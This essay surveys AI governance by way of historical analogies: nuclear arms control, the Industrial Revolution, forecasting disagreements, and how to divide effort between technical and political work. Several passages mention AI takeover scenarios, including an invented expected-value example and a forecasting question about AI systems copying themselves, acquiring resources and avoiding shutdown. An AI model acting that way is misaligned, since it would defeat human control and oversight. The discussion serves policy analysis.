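Many researchers nevertheless take a practical warning from Baruch's plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Salib (2026) similarly argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down AI if the deal leaves it permanently in second place.

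The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, was much more successful. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A country that can survive an attack and still retaliate gains little from more warheads, so both sides could reach a point where they felt they had enough. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point for AI. If a better system always brings a further advantage, the United States and China may never reach the kind of stalemate that made the treaty possible.

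### Experts or blueprints

In a 2020 essay, Dafoe uses this history to argue about how people should prepare. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see that the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on spies, Eastern Europe, the rules of the new United Nations, and the personalities of Truman, Stalin and Baruch, and nobody could have planned for all of that in 1913.

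Dafoe predicts that any blueprint for controlling AI written many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail". He would rather have experts on many subjects who can adapt what they know when the time comes, and whom people in power trust enough to include in their discussions. Writing plans is still good practice for these experts. He guesses that about 80% of the value of research on governing AI comes from things other than the written answers, such as the skills and contacts researchers gain.

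The events of 1946 only partly support this. The United States had brilliant experts, and they did adapt. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) described their plan as "a place to begin" rather than a final scheme. But they could not control what happened next, because Baruch could rewrite their work. If the failure really was overdetermined, more trusted experts would not have prevented it. Dafoe's advice is still sensible, because training experts costs little compared with what a good agreement would be worth.

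Some of the preparation has to be technical. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two jobs that people who write about AI often treat as one. One is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert material from civilian reactors to weapons. The AI equivalent would be checking what developers use their data centres for. The other is arms control verification, which lets rivals check whether each is keeping its promises to the other. It can involve very intrusive inspections, as under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, or rely on distant sensors, as the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban does.

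Panda and McKeon say that politics has obstructed verification more than technology has, and they expect the same with AI. They still recommend doing the technical work now, while an agreement looks unlikely. Inventing and testing a tamper-proof way of counting chips takes much longer than redrafting a treaty. Verification tools could also be useful under many different treaties, so they are a partial exception to Dafoe's scepticism about preparing solutions in advance.

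### What researchers have taken from the nuclear precedent

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of the bomb, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and national safety rules.

Some of the lessons concern technical alignment rather than treaties. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He concludes that an AI developer should not put off safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system, because secrets would leak and rivals would be close behind. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Their finding suggests that alignment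 research may do less good without some limit on the race.

Hendrycks and colleagues borrow from nuclear deterrence to propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a country that tries to dominate through superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. Hatz finds the most optimism among researchers who study domestic safety rules. They would copy nuclear regulators by requiring developers to show that a system's risks stay below a set limit before they proceed.

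The proposal for an "IAEA for AI" has been widely discussed and criticised. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and software changes faster than inspectors can follow. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event has united them on it as Hiroshima did on nuclear weapons.

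The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI is a general purpose technology. A country that renounced advanced AI might give up new medicines and considerable economic growth, whereas renouncing the bomb in 1946 would have done almost no harm to its hospitals and factories. AI's general usefulness also makes inspection harder, because the same data centre could serve a bank and an air force on the same day. One study in the review, on the 1987 missile treaty, therefore recommends making permitted and forbidden AI systems easier to tell apart.

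Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because statesmen once took similar ones seriously. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but an AI treaty could still be impossible to negotiate even if people discuss it seriously.

### Why the AI race is not a second Manhattan Project

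In his post *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze argues that AI differs from the Manhattan Project in its political economy. He says that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" now fund the dangerous technology.

Tooze gives the argument in more detail in an October 2026 column in the Financial Times. A government ran the Manhattan Project, paid for it and decided what to do with the result. AI grew out of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first funded it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and asked for regulation, people suspected them of trying to protect their market position, a motive nobody had reason to suspect in Oppenheimer.

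The contrast is only partial. Tooze himself mentions an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep officials in Washington alarmed. But those contractors depended on government orders, whereas AI companies also sell to the public and borrow from investors.

AI also involves larger sums than the nuclear arms race did. Tooze (2026), in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, cites an estimate that investment in data centres and related infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6% of American GDP a year. That is about $1.3 trillion a year, compared with less than $100 billion a year for the arms race. Prices have roughly doubled since the 1990s, so the real difference is about sixfold, though the economy has also grown a great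 deal.

The amount of money invested in AI makes slowing down much harder politically. As a colleague of Tooze's remarked, winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. An agreement that halved planned AI investment would remove spending worth 1.8% of GDP, nearly as much as the American economy normally grows in a year. Some of the money would go elsewhere, but not immediately, and builders, chip makers, lenders and pension savers would all have reason to object. Americans would probably bear most of the cost. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the figure for China, although that leaves out Chinese state spending.

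Companies can also present their own interests as the nation's. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says talk of an arms race makes any restraint on companies look unpatriotic, like blocking the Manhattan Project. The Bennett School (2026) in Cambridge thinks American and Chinese companies are fighting for market share, and that people mistake this for a contest between nations. It adds that the arms race metaphor harms everyone else by making AI policy look like a matter of choosing a side.

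However, private finance might sometimes make a slowdown easier. The government funded the Manhattan Project, so investors could not have stopped it, but AI companies need to keep raising money. If lenders lost confidence, or if courts made developers pay for serious accidents, spending could fall without a treaty or China's consent. A slowdown of that kind would be hard to control and might not last.

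### What governments did in 2026

States became more involved in AI during 2026, but not in the way they were involved in nuclear weapons in the 1940s. The White House linked its Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project, but private companies kept building the leading models. Gibbons compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of company heads such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to decide whether to release a model. The events of 2026 mostly support Tooze's view of who pays for AI and who makes the decisions about it.

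Yet the rivalry between governments is real. In its latest five-year plan, China calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In its account of the meeting, China also affirmed that humans must keep control of AI.

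In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the U.S.-China agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. She distinguishes it from arms control because it puts no limit on either country's AI and provides no way to verify or enforce anything. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

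A small agreement can be a good place to start. The 1946 negotiations began with the most ambitious plan anyone had proposed and produced nothing, but Washington and Moscow managed to set up a hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaties that followed are now in trouble, however. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. A comparable agreement on AI looks some way off if the two countries with the longest experience of verification cannot keep one on weapons they can count.

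*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Tooze's point about private money helps to explain why. Truman could offer to give up American bombs because his government owned them. An American president who promised China a slowdown would first need the legal power to impose it on companies at home, and enough political support to survive the losses. Some of that support may already exist. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but the poll did not ask how much they would give up to slow it down.

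## How well historical comparisons work as evidence

People use the history of the atomic bomb to argue both for an AI race and for a treaty, so resemblance to the past cannot by itself justify a policy.

### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of an argument from analogy. Two things are alike in some known respects, and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think these planets might be inhabited.

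Reid had no evidence that moons or a spinning planet produce life, and a longer list of similarities would not have helped him much. Counting similarities can even mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder, so life was still more likely on ancient Mars.

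The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore starts from causes and other connections, not from overall resemblance. His test has two parts:

1. In the older case, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the feature people want to infer.
2. There must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it.

Historical comparisons support the conclusion that a new machine can ruin a group of workers while the economy grows. British spinning and lace machines did this by undercutting the women who worked by hand. The same could happen to translators if customers can get good enough translations from AI for almost nothing. Welfare payments would soften the loss but would not stop customers from switching. These comparisons don't show how many people would lose their work.

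A much weaker inference is that AI will eventually raise most people's wages because industrialisation did. British wages rose with output partly because growing mills, railways and ironworks needed more workers. If AI could do nearly all work, growing firms would buy more computing instead, and wages would no longer rise with output. The inference is much stronger if AI leaves plenty of valuable work that only people can do, but Victorian wages are not evidence of whether it will.

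AI resembles steam power equally in both inferences, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI is "like the Industrial Revolution" in general.

Even a good analogy may show only that an idea deserves investigation. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that metal points would attract lightning too. He then wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Easwaran notes in *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's book, that people typically use analogies in areas they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. Advanced AI fits that description fairly well.

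### Forecasters who failed to persuade one another

If historical comparisons and the arguments built on them were strong evidence, people who studied them together should have moved closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the experts as specialists in various areas relevant to existential risk, so they did not all work on AI.

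One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster initially put the chance at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. The institute offered rewards for predicting the other group's forecasts, which gave people a reason to learn that group's best arguments. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the AI experts' was still 25%, which made it ten times as high instead of five.

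Participants may not have thought about this question for long enough, because they had dozens of others to answer. In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller project with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. They discussed existential catastrophe rather than economic growth. The institute defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project. The median was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group.

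| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

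Even the small change in the concerned group's estimate had little to do with the discussion. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started getting from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The two groups could each summarise the other's arguments well, and they agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. But they started from different precedents. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans got there.

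Participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, mostly because the concerned group would worry less if that conclusion was not reached by then.

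Explosive growth would not have settled the forecasters' argument about risk. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought AI that useful would soon be dangerous. Even forecasters in the same group disagreed about this, so people who agree on what the Industrial Revolution implies about growth may still disagree on what it implies about safety.

Twenty-two people are too few to represent everyone who thinks about AI, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants. Less committed people might have changed their minds more easily. Still, the participants' views changed strikingly little after weeks on the subject.

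### Weak arguments and different starting beliefs

The *Asterisk* essay's simple explanation is that the arguments are weak. Its writer, a sceptic about explosive growth, debated the subject in 2023 and says that people are still repeating the same arguments three years later. A growth model like Jones and Tonetti's gives explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so a reader can accept the model and keep almost any forecast. People's views then depend mostly on their prior beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence that has almost nothing to do with AI.

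The standard rule for changing a belief in response to evidence shows why this matters:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if explosive growth were coming than if it were not. A person who puts the chance of explosive growth at 2.5% has odds of 1 to 39, and a person who puts it at 25% has odds of 1 to 3. If both see evidence with a strength of 2, the first moves to about 5% and the second to 40%, so both become more confident but remain far apart. Evidence would need a strength of 13 to bring the first person to 25%. With a strength of 1,000, they would reach about 96% and 99.7% and nearly agree.

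Two reasonable people can therefore agree on how strong each argument is and still disagree about the conclusion. The essay notes that calling an argument weak because it persuades nobody is partly circular. People can also reject strong arguments out of pride or loyalty. In the 2023 project, the groups largely distrusted each other's judgement. Seven of nine sceptics said they would not change their estimates even if several prominent alignment researchers became much less worried.

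Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives a narrower explanation, which is that economists see the tasks AI cannot do as a serious limit on growth, while AI researchers give those limits less weight. This disagreement would be easier to resolve, because economists can measure how much the remaining tasks slow production as AI spreads. Both explanations could be partly right, since people have to guess how serious the limits are before they can measure them, and they probably base that guess on the effects of earlier technologies.

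Starting beliefs can also be criticised. The sceptics draw their rule from a record in which people did all the planning, and the concerned group draws its rule from species that nobody designed or tested, so either rule could fit AI badly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 of the tournament's questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated it more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The questions covered test scores and other short-term results, so they do not show who is right about growth or catastrophe by 2100.

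Another set of forecasts, for AI progress in 2025, was much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The median for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three, but these forecasters also had recent scores on the same tests, so they did not have to choose a historical comparison such as steam or electricity.

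### Who uses which comparison

People who want to reassure the public usually choose precedents that ended well. In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), whose full title says that history "reminds us that tech makes lives better, not worse". An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) concedes that past progress brought inequality, and says there is no reason to expect anything different from AI.

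There is a fair case for starting from the view that new technology is usually good, since most inventions have done more good than harm. *The technology bucket error* defends this view as a rule of thumb, provided that people abandon it when the evidence against it is strong enough. But under Bartha's test, people who apply it to AI need to defend the claim that there is "no reason to expect anything different". Previous machines left people with plenty of work to do and did not pursue goals of their own. If AI differs in either respect, a long run of helpful inventions is weak evidence about its effects.

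In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the United Nations that AI could bring either "a new Renaissance of creativity and discovery" or "a new Industrial Revolution of upheaval and disarray", and called for international cooperation and standards. Koopman (2026), who runs the Abundance Institute, replies in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance* that Altman has history backwards. He points out that about one English child in three died before the age of five around 1800, compared with one in 200 today. During the Renaissance, by contrast, an English builder's daily wage came to buy less food, with less in 1600 than in 1475.

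Altman and Koopman are describing different parts of the same history. "Upheaval" fairly describes what happened to many workers before about 1840, and most of the gains in health came long after that. Koopman measures progress from 1800 to the present, a period that extends well beyond the lifetimes of the people who lived through the bad decades. AI policy has to consider the people who live through the transition as well as later generations.

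Population growth is a more likely cause of the fall in English builders' wages during the Renaissance than patronage. England's population was recovering from the Black Death while the supply of land stayed the same. Koopman blames patronage for the period's poor record on living standards, because princes and other patrons decided what artists and inventors made. But if population growth caused the fall in wages, the fall is not evidence that regulating AI would keep people poor.

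Koopman also warns that the regulation Altman wants would protect companies like OpenAI. Whether it would depends on the rules. An expensive licence for every developer would protect a large company from small rivals, but a duty that applied only to the largest companies would not.

Tooze thinks people turn to historical comparisons in large part for comfort. When they are uncertain, they choose a story whose ending they already know. The nuclear arms race, for example, was frightening, but the superpowers managed it and one side won the Cold War. People also leave out the worst parts, so they talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima. Tooze accepts that a hopeful story can rally people, but he worries that it makes them underestimate both the danger and how new the situation is.

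This describes Schlott's title better than it describes people who compare humans to gorillas, since they are unlikely to be looking for comfort. A precedent can also frighten people too much. But Tooze does identify a real bias in the historical record. Historians can study only disasters that people survived, so a list of past technologies will never include one that killed everyone.

### Motives and truth

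OpenAI would benefit from rules that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow, and people who want less regulation benefit from optimistic histories of technology. May argues in *Why smart people make weak arguments* that incentives mislead AI's critics as well as its promoters. Writers and artists whose livelihoods are at risk may accept poor arguments against AI that they would reject on another subject.

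This doesn't show that any of their comparisons are false. An oil company that complains about wind turbines killing birds has an obvious motive, but turbines do kill birds, and finding out whether they kill enough to matter requires counting the deaths.

Motives matter more when people have many precedents to choose from. Maas's literature review of AI metaphors lists dozens, covering what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for and what it does to society. A lawyer who calls AI a product will think first of liability for defects, while one who calls it a weapon will think of arms control. An advocate can nearly always find a precedent that fits their policy, so finding one is very weak evidence for the policy, though the precedent itself may still be good.

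It is useful to check whether a historical precedent has implications that the person citing it would rather not accept. Someone who cites the Industrial Revolution to argue that AI will make people rich should also consider the handloom weavers and the Factory Acts. Advocates of regulation who cite it should consider how much poorer people would be today if Parliament had banned the power loom.

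People can also change their reasons for a conclusion without noticing that they are protecting it. Garfinkel has warned about this in the community that prioritises AI risk. Many people there first worried about a sudden leap to a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal. Some later put more weight on gradual loss of control, war or the concentration of power, but still concluded that AI should be a top priority.

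Such a change can be justified. Doctors believed smoking was harmful before they understood most of the ways it causes disease, and later discoveries strengthened their view. A community can also find better arguments as more people work on a problem. The change is suspicious when an argument that once provided most of the support fails and nobody's confidence falls. Suppose someone puts a risk at 20%, with 15 points of that coming from one argument. If that argument fails, the estimate should drop to about 5% until new reasons justify raising it. Garfinkel did roughly this when he cut his estimate of the risk to a tenth of what it had been.

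The same check applies to people who think AI is a normal technology. If they first expect slow progress because AI cannot do a task, and then, once it can, because firms will be slow to use it, they should say whether being wrong the first time made them less confident. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly avoid this problem because slow adoption was already their main reason for expecting slow progress in 2025.

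### Belief that AI is inevitable

A comparison can also affect the future it is supposed to predict. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, while strong sceptics think nobody can usefully predict technology that far ahead. Weaker versions of both positions make probabilistic claims.

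Fisher and Severini argue that the camps disagree on three questions that technical knowledge alone cannot answer: whether intelligence can exist outside living things, how much history a forecaster should use, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. On the last question, they say progress accelerates if new ideas grow faster than the bottlenecks that hold them back, stays steady if both grow at the same rate, and stagnates if the bottlenecks grow faster.

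A long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows how hard the question is. Kurzweil sees exponential progress that will continue for a long time. Modis expects an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The growth rate of a simple S-curve is:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − current level ÷ ceiling)

When growth has reached 5% of its ceiling, it is only 5% slower than it would be with no ceiling, so noisy data can fit growth with or without one. Forecasters have gone wrong in both directions. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from coal production, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

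Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have a heavy burden of proof because they must defend an answer to all three questions. This is convincing against anyone who says that transformation is certain, but less so against someone who gives it a 20% chance. A sceptic who gives it almost no chance also has a heavy burden. Some of the questions are becoming easier to test. Whether a machine is "really" intelligent may remain a philosophical question, but forecasters can check what it does, and the institute's results show that by mid-2025 AI systems did more than either group had expected.

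Fisher and Severini's most useful argument is that if advanced AI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Companies and governments that think it is inevitable have a strong reason to build it first, and their spending makes it more likely.

Beliefs about a technology can affect how quickly developers build a method that works and how much care they take, though they cannot make a method work. A president who hears that AI will spread as unstoppably as electricity may see no point in negotiating a limit with China, and the lack of a limit will then look like proof that nobody could have agreed on one.

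## How each comparison divides effort between technical and political work

People who cannot tell which comparison is right can decide what to work on by asking how likely each one is to hold, how much people stand to lose if it does, and how much their own work could reduce that loss. Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out like electricity might still spend most of their time on the possibility that it won't.

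### Dafoe's three perspectives

In his 2020 essay, Dafoe describes three perspectives on advanced AI and the kind of work each one favours.

People who take the superintelligence perspective imagine one AI agent, or a few, with abilities far beyond anyone else's. This is most plausible if AI improves very suddenly. People would have to make such a system safe, keep rival developers from cutting corners in a race to build it, and decide who controls it and how to share what it produces. Dafoe calls this last task "constitution design".

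Under the ecology perspective, the world instead has many different AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies. In Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, machine minds displace people from the economy without a single moment when a superintelligence takes over. Eric Drexler, whom Dafoe also cites, expects many narrow services, each better than people at its own task, and thinks they would be easier to build safely than one general agent.

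The general purpose technology perspective is closest to what most economists and policy analysts think. On this view, even fairly mundane AI could lower labour's share of income, make surveillance cheaper or upset the balance between nuclear powers. For instance, better undersea sensors might reveal where a country hides its missile submarines, and a government that fears losing them may be quicker to fire its missiles.

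This last perspective draws attention to structural risk, which Dafoe illustrates with the combustion engine. The engine made urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change possible, and it is hard to blame any one person for these. By contrast, when a driver deliberately runs someone over or a manufacturer sells cars with bad brakes, somebody could have prevented the harm shortly before it happened by being kinder or more careful. Nobody could have prevented sprawl that way. Families bought cars and moved further out, shops followed them, and people then needed a car to buy food.

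If a few groups are about to build a superintelligence, it makes sense to work closely with them to improve their safety research, their culture and how they run themselves. On the other two perspectives, the total risk may be just as high, but it is spread over many more situations, and existing institutions have more influence over the outcome. Dafoe thinks these perspectives call for a broader range of work, with help from social scientists and policymakers. He compares this to cancer, where policies that reduce smoking can do more good than spending on chemotherapy. Since he takes all three perspectives seriously, he wants AI safety to become a "Metropolis" with close links to other fields, rather than an isolated "Island".

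Dafoe's division does not fully match the one between technical and political work. For example, the superintelligence perspective suggests working at leading AI companies, and improving the culture of such a company is institutional work. Dafoe also admits that it is harder to set priorities when a broad range of work is relevant, because people can no longer dismiss most subjects.

Makrehchi draws policy lessons from three precedents. He uses the nuclear comparison to support outside audits, incident reports, tracking of computing power and export controls. He uses the Industrial Revolution to support retraining, wage insurance, competition policy and publicly provided computing. Fifty years of computing lead him to expect that a few companies will dominate AI production even as its use spreads, and that people will lose more privacy.

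Makrehchi calls the three comparisons complementary and wants governments to prepare for all of them. But some of the policies conflict. Export controls limit who has powerful systems, while competition policy and open standards are meant to spread them more widely. A government that adopts all of these policies still has to decide which danger to prioritize.

### An invented example

A small calculation shows how someone could make that choice. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured anything like them. Suppose a person considers three cases. In the electricity case, AI is a technology people can control. In the industrial case, it changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did and strips workers of their power. In the takeover case, AI systems may take control themselves. One unit of work might be a year's work by one team.

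| | Electricity case | Industrial case | Takeover case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that this case is right | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Size of the possible loss | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Share of the loss that one unit of technical work prevents | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Share of the loss that one unit of political work prevents | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |

For each case, the expected gain from a unit of work is:

chance of the case × size of the loss × share of the loss prevented

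Adding up the three cases gives:

- **Technical work:** 0 + 0.003 + 0.2 = 0.203
- **Political work:** 0.005 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.075

Technical work comes out about 2.7 times as valuable as political work, although this person thinks there is an 80% chance that AI systems will never threaten to take control. Nearly all the value of technical work comes from the case where they do. More than half the value of political work also comes from that case, because the possible loss is so large.

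The order is easy to reverse. Here are the results after changing one assumption at a time:

| | Technical work | Political work |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.203 | 0.075 |
| Industrial case 45% likely, takeover case 5% | 0.0545 | 0.060 |
| Political work prevents 1.2% of the loss in the takeover case | 0.203 | 0.275 |

If the electricity case stays at 50%, the two kinds of work are equally valuable when the chance of the takeover case is about 5.6%. The median estimates of the sceptical and concerned forecasters of 2023 fell on either side of this figure, although both groups were estimating something slightly different, the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

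The size of the loss matters too. If the loss in the takeover case were 20 instead of 100, technical and political work would rank equally if the chances stayed the same. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today might choose a lower number for this loss than someone who also counts the generations that would never exist.

People can look for evidence about the chances. Makrehchi suggests several tests of whether AI is still following the path of earlier technologies. One is whether AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight, which would make the takeover case more likely. Another is whether labour markets, schools and law adapt to AI within years or are overwhelmed within months. If they were overwhelmed, the industrial case would be more likely than the electricity case.

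Evidence about how much political work could do in the takeover case is harder to find. In the example, political work becomes the better choice once it prevents more than 0.84% of the loss from takeover, about four times the original assumption. Whether that is realistic depends on whether governments could slow or stop a dangerous project and would start early enough.

### What people could leave to aligned AI

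In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject the argument for working almost entirely on technical alignment and leaving other problems for later. According to that argument, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and no other problem would matter, whereas people could ask an aligned one to solve their other problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times its actual speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They accept that some work can wait. If AI will soon be much better at finding new drugs, a chemist who searches for them by hand today will gain only a short head start. Nanotechnology will probably arrive after people have very capable AI to help them with it.

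Other problems will arrive before superintelligence can help with them. A politician or company head could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. Whoever did this would control the superintelligence when it came, and would be unlikely to ask it to restore democracy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI alone, because AI systems could take over more easily with the help of people who already had power.

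Some solutions also take years, however clever the advisers are. Countries have to negotiate treaties and build institutions, and voters or shareholders may need years to replace a bad leader. Early rules can also last for decades. The main treaty on outer space has barely changed in nearly sixty years, so norms that governments agree on now for autonomous weapons could still apply when the weapons are far more capable.

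One example is a bargain that countries could strike only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Suppose the United States expects an 80% chance of getting there first and China a 20% chance. China would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having everything, since even a fifth would make it vastly richer than it is today. The United States has a similar reason to accept a guaranteed 80%. They would have to agree before either country wins, because the winner would no longer gain anything by sharing.

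Like promises to the nineteenth-century poor, this bargain is weak because it depends on the stronger side keeping its word afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that such a commitment would be very hard to make credible, but suggest that AI might help. The history of the atomic bomb is a further warning, because when the United States proposed international control in 1946, everyone already knew it had won the race.

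Work done now can also affect how much a future superintelligence helps. In 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. Changing the rules might give a government good advice months earlier, which could matter a great deal if each month brought nearly a year of normal progress.

So the argument for leaving everything to aligned AI fails as a general rule, but it helps sort political work by how hard mistakes are to undo. A failed retraining scheme can be replaced in a few years, perhaps with better advice from AI, while a dictatorship that no longer needs its citizens' work is much harder to undo. People who care about the long run therefore have more reason to work on limits to power than on the details of retraining. But a worker who loses a job next year can't wait for a superintelligence, and helping that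 worker is worthwhile even if it has no long-term effect.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most of the challenges of the Industrial Revolution "were not about steam engines". Factory inspectors and voting reformers did not need to know how to build one. Similarly, some of the people most useful in preparing for AI may be experts on constitutions, space law or arms control.

### Ngo's case for political thinking

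In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo says he thinks his field has become too influential to treat politics as a side issue. He divides the field's history into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, a few people worked out the basic ideas. In the second, they founded organisations and looked for a small number of very large successes. In the third, which is under way now, AI safety affects laws, summits and the largest AI companies.

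This makes mistakes more serious, because a bad law can harm a whole country, while a failed start-up loses its investors' money. Ngo therefore wants people in AI safety to think much harder about what drives politics over decades, and to be ready to adapt when other powerful groups get involved.

Ngo uses environmentalism as a cautionary example. He argues that environmentalists made climate change worse by blocking nuclear power, and even says they caused it, though he asks his audience to take his claims at about 80% of their strength. One commenter objects that coal, oil and gas companies were already causing climate change. That seems right, but Ngo needs only the milder claim that a well-intentioned movement can block something that would have helped. AI safety campaigners could do the same by winning rules so burdensome that companies find it harder to adopt new safety methods.

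The invented example above assumes that every unit of work does some good, so it leaves out this danger. Suppose political work increased the loss in the takeover case by 0.2% instead of reducing it by 0.2%. Its total value would fall from 0.075 to −0.005, so a well-meaning campaign would do slightly more harm than good. Technical work can also backfire, for instance if a new safety method makes developers confident enough to release a dangerous system sooner.

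Ngo also thinks that two groups will fight over AI safety. One fears anarchy, in which a handful of terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon, and wants central control. The other fears that whoever has central control will use it to rule everyone, and wants AI to be widely distributed. Each group's solution worsens the problem the other fears, and the same conflict is implicit in Makrehchi's list of policies. Ngo suggests studying how the American Constitution was designed to prevent both anarchy and tyranny through checks and balances. He would also like governments to use AI to govern, perhaps as a neutral adviser in political disputes, but says he does not yet know what this would look like.

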